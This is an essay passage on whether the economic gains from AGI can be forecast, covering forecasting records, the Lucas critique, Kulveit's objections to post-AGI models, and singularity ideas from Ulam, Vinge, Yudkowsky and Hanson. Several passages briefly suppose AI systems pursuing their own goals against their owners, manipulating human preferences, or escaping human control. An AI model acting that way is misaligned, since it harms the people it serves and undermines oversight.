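A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. These scores look excellent partly because most countries didn't change. Someone who gave every country a 0% chance of becoming a nuclear power would have scored only 0.12 over 25 years.

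The nuclear experts did better than that, and better than the other forecasters. When they thought a country was more likely than not to become a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Experts on borders had no such advantage, and errors about borders grew 2.5 times faster with the time horizon than errors about nuclear weapons. So some long-range forecasting is possible, but expertise doesn't guarantee it.

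This is very little evidence to apply to AGI. The five nuclear changes involve only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appear in both years' questions. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly and describe the period as placid. None of the questions concerned technology or the division of income.

The study also shows how an unprecedented event could reverse the ranking of forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. Similarly, economists who have been right about ordinary growth for decades could be less accurate than other forecasters about AGI, and we couldn't tell beforehand from their record.

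Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are suspiciously regular. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2014 study which found that experts tended to predict AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. The 2023 survey of AI researchers fits this pattern, with a median of 2047, 24 years ahead. But that median was 13 years earlier than the one from the year before, so the researchers may have been responding to real progress.

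### Recent forecasts about AI

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The table combines some of these with results from two later surveys:

| Question | Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
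| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | 2022 | $4.50 (superforecasters), $3.50 (experts) | $7.50 |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, end of 2025 | 2024–25 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 2024–25 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
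| Longest software task (in hours of expert work) that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 8 |

The tournament's forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology, so readers can't correct such forecasts by assuming that experts are always too cautious. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Those rules have a good record because large changes are rare, and they would fail if AGI caused one.

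The FrontierMath and revenue forecasts come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which covers 421 people, mostly early in their careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecasts for test scores were mostly close, but AI companies earned almost twice as much as the forecasters expected. The survey gave them a slightly outdated starting figure for revenue, which explains only part of the error. Predicting AI's abilities fairly well therefore didn't enable these forecasters to predict how much AI companies would earn, even a year ahead.

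Detailed AI forecasts have missed in both directions. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the scenario's prediction for 2025, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but that company valuations were behind. Also in August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* found that AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than its author had predicted in January. Progress was far ahead of her predictions in mathematics but only on schedule at organizing events.

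In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks by 2100. The accurate forecasters didn't agree with each other about the distant future, so a good short-term record didn't show whose long-term views to trust. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* likens the tournament's long-range forecasts to opinion polls. Long-range opinions also change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040 after nine months, and the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, had risen from 38% to 53%.

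### Why measured relationships might not last

Extending a trend or applying a past estimate works only if the relationship behind it still holds. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships measured under one policy may break down under another, because people adapt. The standard example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment used to fall whenever inflation jumped to 5%, because prices rose before wages did and firms hired more people. If a government then keeps inflation at 5% permanently, workers will come to expect it and ask for wage increases to match, and unemployment will return to its old level.

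Estimates of how people save have the same weakness. Today's saving rates come from people who expect to earn wages for most of their lives. People who expected machines to take their jobs might save far more, and then capital would accumulate faster than today's rates imply. Better statistical methods don't remove the problem. *Predictive economics* (2025) warns that machine-learning models can also fail after a change of regime, particularly when people adapt strategically.

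Economists responded to Lucas by building models from individual decisions, as *Economic World Model* (2026) describes. They hoped that tastes, technology and resources would stay the same when policy changed, so that models based on them would still work. Uneasy Money's *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) calls it "mind-boggling" that Lucas's followers consider these models immune to his argument. Even if the models do hold up when monetary policy changes, AGI would change technology, including the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, and it might also change tastes.

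Lucas's argument leaves open that some relationships may still hold after a structural change. The US labor share, for example, stayed near 60% for half a century, through oil shocks and large changes in taxes. His argument is a reason to ask what has kept a relationship stable and whether that cause would persist. If the labor share was stable because machines needed operators, full automation would remove the cause.

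The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, but that nobody can predict it scientifically. Anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it, so nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on such discoveries.

People can sometimes predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it is. The forecasters who expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath didn't know which methods would achieve it. But who gets the gains depends on what is discovered as well as how quickly, and two discoveries that raise test scores by the same amount could divide the gains differently. If the best AI needs enormous data centers, their owners could keep much of the income, but if someone finds an algorithm that works equally well on a laptop, competition would pass most of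 the gains to users.

### How small differences grow

Even if people knew which relationships would survive, they would need to measure them very precisely. Take the production function from the first section, with a starting capital share of 35% and constant technology, and compare an elasticity of substitution of 0.9 with one of 1.1:

| Growth in capital per worker | Capital share at 0.9 | Capital share at 1.1 |
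|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% | 36% |
| 10-fold | 29% | 40% |
| 1,000-fold | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000,000-fold | 10% | 65% |

The two shares differ by about three percentage points after capital per worker doubles. Zidar and Zwick attribute a change of about that size to how American business owners report their income, so ordinary data could easily fail to distinguish the two cases. After a thousandfold increase, which takes about 26 years at 30% a year, owners receive either a fifth or half of all income. Published estimates of the elasticity differ by much more than 0.2.

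Wages are less sensitive to the elasticity. After the thousandfold increase, the average wage is about 8 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.9, and about 14 times at 1.1. Someone who predicted only that wages would rise a great deal would be right in both cases. But that prediction depends on the form of the production function staying the same, and AGI might change it.

### Kulveit's criticism of economic models

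In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that most economic models of the world after AGI leave readers more confused than if they had simply admitted they didn't know. He doesn't object to the mathematics, which he says is usually right. He objects to assumptions so familiar that economists rarely state them:

| Assumption | How AGI might break it |
|---|---|
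| Only people consume | AI systems that own capital and have goals could spend income on those goals |
| People's preferences are stable | AI could change what people want, much as parents change what a five-year-old wants |
| Someone enforces property rights | Ownership is often a row in a database, and a state has to be willing and able to enforce it |
| Agents are separate and can be counted | Developers could copy, merge or split AI systems |

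He also doubts that "capital" and "labor" will remain separate categories. Machines can be owned and produced quickly, whereas workers learn, make decisions and cannot be owned. AI could have the abilities of workers and be produced as quickly as machines.

One of his examples is comparative advantage, the argument that people will still have work because even a very capable AI has limited time. If someone can start another copy of the AI, using it for one job doesn't make it unavailable for another, and the relevant cost is that of running the copy. The theory would still be true if human pay fell to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which in the United States would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour. At that wage, dealing with a slow human worker might be more trouble than the work was worth.

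Kulveit illustrates how such assumptions add up. If an analysis depends on ten of them, and each has a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold only 0.6% of the time:

$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but many of them depend on whether people keep control of AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people keep control, and that each assumption is 95% likely to hold if they do and 25% likely if they don't. Each assumption still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold together is now about 30%.

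A false assumption also doesn't always make the conclusion false. If the ten assumptions are independent but each failure has only a one-in-four chance of overturning the conclusion, it still holds about 35% of the time. Kulveit would reply that he means considerations important enough to reverse the result. But two reversals would cancel out, so a yes-or-no conclusion would be right about half the time. The analysis would then be worthless as a guide, but not almost certainly wrong.

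Kulveit's estimates are more pessimistic. He gives the central assumptions of Trammell and Patel's essay around a 1% chance of holding, and those behind Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity 0.1%. These figures are his judgments and don't come from the calculation.

### Replies from economists and others

An economist who works on AGI largely agreed with Kulveit and blamed academic publishing. Reviewers dislike unfamiliar models, so a paper that makes a small change to a standard model is easier to publish than one that questions whether capital and labor are still separate.

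Another commenter asked which conclusions fail, since allowing AI systems to consume, for instance, doesn't obviously undermine the prediction that growth would explode or that the labor share would fall. This seems right, because if AI systems owned the machines, output could grow just as fast and people's work could still earn a negligible share. Kulveit's criticism is strongest against the second half of Trammell and Patel's argument, in which the income goes to today's wealthy families, because that half depends much more on the assumptions about consumption and property.

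A third reply reduced most of the objections to two concerns, that AI might act against people's interests and that laws and markets might break down, and suggested that Trammell could state that he assumes neither will happen. Kulveit answered with an example in which neither happens. A philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science, lets AI systems run it because they are more reliable than human trustees, and has it reinvest everything it earns. The AI systems do what the philanthropist asked and nobody breaks the law, but no person receives the income. If such foundations grew faster than the rest of the economy, people could end up with a very small share of it.

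Kulveit accepts models that cover a narrow question and state their limits, and he names Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistakes he describes. Models can also show which assumptions deserve the most attention. Wossnig varied the inputs to his simulation together and measured how much each contributed to the spread in the results. In his simulation, inequality depended mainly on how much returns differ between households, and less on how strongly people avoid wealth taxes, though his estimate of the effect of tax avoidance was imprecise. This method can't test anything the model leaves out, such as whether a government stops enforcing property rights.

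### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast about AGI can change what governments and investors do, and so change the outcome, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. Suppose the chance of extreme income concentration is 80% if governments do nothing and 20% if they act, and the chance that they act equals the probability of concentration that forecasters publish. If forecasters publish 80%, the true chance drops to 32%. If they publish 50%, governments act half the time and the true chance is 50%, so the forecast is correct.

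Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can in principle account for people's reactions to it. But forecasters would have to know how people will react, and nobody has seen how governments respond to AGI.

Some forecasters avoid the problem by leaving policy out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters previously hadn't agreed on whether they were allowing for government action. The change makes the forecasts clearer but harder to grade, because the assumption fails if governments slow AI down. The forecasters also publish policy proposals, which may help make the assumption false.

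A forecast can change investment in ways that make the forecast more or less likely to come true. Companies that expect AGI soon build more data centers, which could make it arrive sooner. But if everyone expected chipmakers to keep most of the profit, other firms would have a strong reason to design rival chips, and their competition could make the forecast false. Forecasts of who will gain are especially likely to cause their own failure in this way, because people who expect to lose can try to change the outcome.

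### What may still be predictable

Physical limits apply whatever people believe. Sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to Earth as people use, according to Trammell and Korinek. If energy use grew 30% a year, it would exceed all of that sunlight in about 33 years, so growth at that rate can't last long on Earth, however capable AI becomes. Output could keep growing for longer if each unit of energy produced more value, and physics alone sets no simple limit on that.

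Accounting identities still hold after any structural change. If the labor share fell from 53% to 5%, output per worker would have to rise at least 10.6-fold to prevent the average wage from falling. People can't all become net lenders to each other, because every loan is somebody's debt. Identities can rule out inconsistent forecasts, but they don't show which consistent one will come true. They also depend on how income is classified. If an AI system legally owned itself and sold its services, statisticians would have to decide whether its earnings were wages or profit, and the labor share could be near 0% or near 100% depending on their choice.

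Popper accepted predictions of the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow", and much of what economists can say about AGI takes this form. In Wossnig's simulation, a wealth tax reduces the wealth Gini from about 0.63 to 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income barely changes it. He presents this as a comparison of policies under his assumptions, not a forecast for any country. The ranking of the two policies could be useful even if the Gini estimates are wrong.

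Predicting who will receive the income is much harder, because it requires knowing which conditions will hold. For example, a forecast that chipmakers will take most of the gains depends on how much compute AGI needs, how quickly rivals can copy the chips, and what governments tax.

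## The singularity as a picture of what cannot be foreseen

Some writers think nobody can know who will gain from AGI because it would be a "singularity", a point past which prediction fails. The word can also mean growth that reaches infinity at a finite date, or machines that rapidly make themselves smarter. People often treat evidence for one kind of singularity as evidence for another.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

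The earliest well-known use of "singularity" in this sense is in an obituary, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalls a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about technology that kept advancing faster and seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers credit von Neumann with the word, but Ulam doesn't say which of them chose it, and he doesn't mention machines smarter than people. He also writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right. Von Neumann then thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but it didn't come.

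The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of runaway machine intelligence in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design even better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought that such a machine would probably exist by the end of the century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined the two ideas. In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, entry *Singularity*). In his better-known essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he writes of "an opaque wall across the future" and a point where we must discard our models, but doesn't use the black hole comparison.

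Others have since moved the comparison from the center of the black hole to its edge. *Event Horizon Thesis*, by steven0461, likens our position to that of someone who can't see past the event horizon, the boundary from which no light escapes. General relativity fails at the center, where its equations give infinite answers, but it still works at the horizon, and physicists can calculate what happens just inside even though nobody outside can see it. No future economy can be observed in advance, with or without AGI, so the important question is whether our models would still work after AGI.

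Vinge himself made several predictions about the period leading up to the singularity. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, until only a small elite did truly productive work and there was "true technological unemployment". He also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045. By "singularity" he meant a period of extremely fast change, and he accepted that growth would remain finite. By 2026 some technology executives, including Sam Altman, were saying that the singularity had already begun. They can't have meant that the future could not be foreseen, since their companies were signing multi-year contracts for computing.

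### Three schools that disagree

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these ideas into three schools, each with a modest claim and a strong one. This table condenses Yudkowsky (2007):

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict when new technologies will arrive |
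| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future very strange | Nobody can predict anything after they arrive |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one other, so AI surges far beyond human ability |

The strong claims conflict, though the modest ones support each other. Someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to 2099 is making a prediction of the kind the event-horizon school rules out. That person also assumes that chips designed by superhuman machines would improve no faster than chips designed by people, which contradicts an intelligence explosion. The claim that AI will surge far beyond human ability also conflicts with the event-horizon school, because it is a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon.

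The strong claims also have different implications for predicting who will gain. If change follows smooth curves, extending the recent decline in the labor share is a reasonable start. If there is an intelligence explosion, that trend is of little use, and who owns the leading AI when the explosion begins could matter enormously. If nothing is predictable, neither the trend nor the ownership of the leading AI would help us predict who gains.

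Whether an explosion happens depends on how many further improvements each improvement triggers. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and then the process dies out. At 1.1 it never stops, and the fiftieth round contains about 117 improvements. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson argued that this average could easily fall because people make the easiest improvements first. Computers had made chip designers far more productive for decades, yet chips kept improving at a steady pace because the design problems got harder. This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion is automatic, but it doesn't rule one out, because the number of human designers grew slowly, whereas companies could run millions of copies of an AI designer.

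### How growth can reach infinity

In mathematics, a singularity can be a point where an equation's answer becomes infinite. Ordinary exponential growth never gets there. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the growth rate itself rises quickly enough as output rises, for example because a larger economy pays for more research. The simplest version is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = a\,Y^{1+e}$$

where *Y* is output, *a* is the growth rate when output is 1, and *e* measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If *e* is zero, growth is exponential. If *e* is positive, output becomes infinite after

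$$t^* = \frac{1}{a\,e\,Y_0^{\,e}}$$

years, where $Y_0$ is output at the start. With *a* = 0.03, *e* = 0.5 and a starting output of 1, this is 1/0.015, or about 67 years:

| Year | Output | Growth rate per year | Output with steady 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 33 | 4 | 6% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 16 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 60 | 100 | 30% | 6 |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% | 7 |

(The growth rates are for that moment, with continuous compounding.) Output first doubles after 19.5 years, and each later doubling takes 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 67 years.

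No real economy could follow this curve to the end. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford remarked in 1998 that a simple "resistive term" is enough to remove any singularity, and that the world always contains such a term. Suppose energy use rises in proportion to output, and people can use at most 5,000 times as much energy as today, roughly what sunlight delivers to Earth. The curve reaches that ceiling about 11 months before the date when it becomes infinite. So the equation could be right for almost 66 years and then fail in the last one. The infinity marks where the model fails, but doesn't show what happens instead. The world would have changed beyond recognition well before then, so ruling out infinite output doesn't rule out explosive growth.

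The date is also very hard to estimate. If *e* is 0.1 instead of 0.5, output becomes infinite in 333 years instead of 67, yet output after the first 20 years differs by only about 10%. The infinite income in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, shortly before 2060, should be treated with the same caution. Nordhaus avoids some of this difficulty by testing for acceleration in the data instead of predicting a date. Even a perfect estimate of *e* would let us predict only total output, because the equation doesn't describe how output is divided among people.

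### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

One equation of this kind has just passed its infinite date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted it to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In many species, crowding slows growth because individuals compete for food. They argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might improve living conditions and grow faster. Their best fit was

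$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This corresponds to an *e* of about 1, and *N* becomes infinite when *t* is 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The typical error was only about 7%. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years from the evidence available in his time. Our great-great-grandchildren would not starve, they wrote, but would be "squeezed to death".

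Comparing the formula with United Nations estimates shows how it failed:

| Middle of year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | About 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

Shendruk (2026) likewise finds in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula worked until the 1990s. But the process behind it had begun to fail much earlier. Ortiz-Ospina (2026) reports in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* that population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year. The formula gives only about 1.6% for that year, so population ran ahead of the curve, which took three decades to catch up. For about 30 years after growth began to slow, anyone who checked only the number of people would have thought the theory was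 doing well.

Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on future technology, pointed out in 1998 that parents who expect their children to survive and can count on a pension no longer need large families. Education for women also mattered. More technology stopped leading to more people, so much more of the extra output could raise income per person than in the farming era.

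Time reported that von Foerster didn't really expect the population to become infinite, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, calls his paper tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster's paper proposed holding the population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. The world average is now a little over two, and the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

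The missed date is weak evidence against explosive growth from AGI. Population growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, and companies weigh different things when deciding whether to build more robots. Something else, such as a shortage of energy or land, would have to stop growth from AGI, and the owners of whatever ran short would probably gain. Economists could therefore learn something about how income would be divided by asking what would keep growth from becoming infinite.

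### Predicting a smarter mind

In its third meaning, the singularity is a point beyond which we can't foresee what will happen, and this doesn't depend on anything becoming infinite. Vinge told Wired in 1995, in an interview archived by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable" once machines surpass us. The usual argument is that only a superintelligence could always predict what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky's example is that you would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

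This argument rules out predicting every move, but a weak player can still predict the result. Chess ratings turn the difference between two players, *d*, into an expected score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points higher than their opponent should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points higher should score 99%. We can calculate this without knowing any of the moves. Similarly, steven0461 notes that if we know what a superintelligence wants, we can predict that it will probably get it, even if we don't know how.

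This reply is less helpful for predicting who gains. In chess, everyone knows which side the computer is playing for. If AI systems reliably served their owners, we could expect the owners to do well, but if the systems had their own goals, by the same reasoning we would expect the owners to lose. The reply is also little help when the competitors are equals. If ten companies had equally capable AI, we couldn't tell from its superior intelligence which of them would end up with the profit, or whether competition would pass it on to customers.

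In 1998 Hanson published a collection of responses to Vinge, several of which disputed the claim that the future would be unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that we could predict much of it from the values of whoever created the first superintelligence, because the superintelligence could reshape the world to fit those values. He expected the world to settle into one of a fairly small number of outcomes, each corresponding to a value that influential people held at the time. On this view, predicting who gains means finding out who would control the first superintelligence and what they would want. This assumes that the builders succeed in giving the machine their values, and Bostrom acknowledged that a mistake could prevent that.

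The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that a prediction doesn't have to be certain to be useful. If the future were completely unpredictable, every possibility would be equally likely, but physics already excludes some of them. Even a superintelligence almost certainly couldn't send a signal faster than light. Nielsen was much less confident about social, political and economic institutions, which are hard to forecast even today. Physics can limit the size of the economic gains from AGI, but these institutions largely determine who receives them.

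Scarcity would also remain, since a superintelligence would still need energy and somewhere to put its computers. Max More, another contributor, added that it would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organizations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument is strongest for the early stages and weakens as machines take over the factories, laboratories and companies that would otherwise slow a superintelligence down.

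Hanson replied that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and can also pool their knowledge to understand things that no individual could. He expected our view of the future to become gradually less clear the further ahead we look, rather than being blocked at a particular point. This is a good argument against the idea that smarter minds must be completely incomprehensible, but a mind could be understandable in principle and still act too fast for anyone to keep up.

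Sandberg's contribution deals most directly with who gains. He asked whether new technology would spread faster than the leaders could pull ahead. Mobile phones had seemed like toys for rich Swedes in the 1980s, but by 1998 a large part of the population had one. If growth were faster, inequality could become much larger even if technology spread as quickly as it does now. Suppose one group always copies another's technology after five years. If the technology raises productivity by 2% a year, the leaders are about 10% more productive than the followers, but if it doubles productivity every year, they are 32 times as productive.

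### An economy of copied minds

Hanson later tried to describe a world that some people considered unknowable. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that engineers can scan human brains and run them as software before anyone builds other AI of similar ability. He calls these emulations "ems" and uses standard economics and other sciences to work out how they would live.

Hanson's central argument about pay is that competition would push an em's pay down to little more than the cost of running it. If an em costs $1,000 a year to run and can earn $50,000, it is profitable to keep making copies until pay falls close to $1,000. Unless there are jobs that only people can do, a person who needs $20,000 a year to live can't compete and has to retire. Hanson expects people to live on what they own, and some could become very rich, since he thinks the economy might double about once a month. Someone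 with $10,000 in a fund that kept pace would have about $41 million after a year. Someone who invested the same amount a month later would have half as much, and someone who owned nothing would need help from others.

This forecast resembles the account in which capital owners receive almost everything, and it shows how much a forecaster can derive from a few definite assumptions. But it requires property rights to survive an enormous economic upheaval, and the monthly doubling relies partly on Hanson's growth modes, which are thin evidence. As of 2026, AI has also advanced a long way without anyone emulating a human brain.

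Ems are also easier to predict than the minds that worried Vinge most. He called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". Because ems are copies of people, Hanson can use what we know about human behavior to predict theirs. Vinge's "strong superhumanity" involves different kinds of minds, which might merge or change size as needed. Hanson's argument about pay could still apply to these minds, because it requires only cheap copying and competition, but his predictions about how ems would think and organize their societies would be much less reliable for them.

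### What the metaphor does for the question of who gains

The metaphor is a useful warning against confident forecasts. Von Foerster's formula fitted almost two thousand years of data but predicted 58 times too many people for 2026. A production function fitted to a century of wages and profits could fail just as badly after AGI.

But the metaphor doesn't distinguish between things that are hard to predict and things that aren't. Nobody can name the company that will earn the most in 2050, but it is much easier to predict that someone with no assets, wage or transfers will have no income, however clever the machines are. Sandberg complained that people used the singularity to end discussion, the way believers say "It is the Will of God". If a government says it is too early to plan because the future is unknowable, the existing distribution of property carries over into the new economy, and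 people who already own a great deal would have little reason to object.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the singularity, but he wrote that people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", even if the right choice wasn't clear. Bostrom argued that if what follows the singularity were unknowable, nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well, because no action could be expected to help. The same argument would undercut the case for building AGI. A developer who promises that AGI will make everyone rich is predicting who gains, and so can't reject other people's predictions on the grounds that nobody can know.
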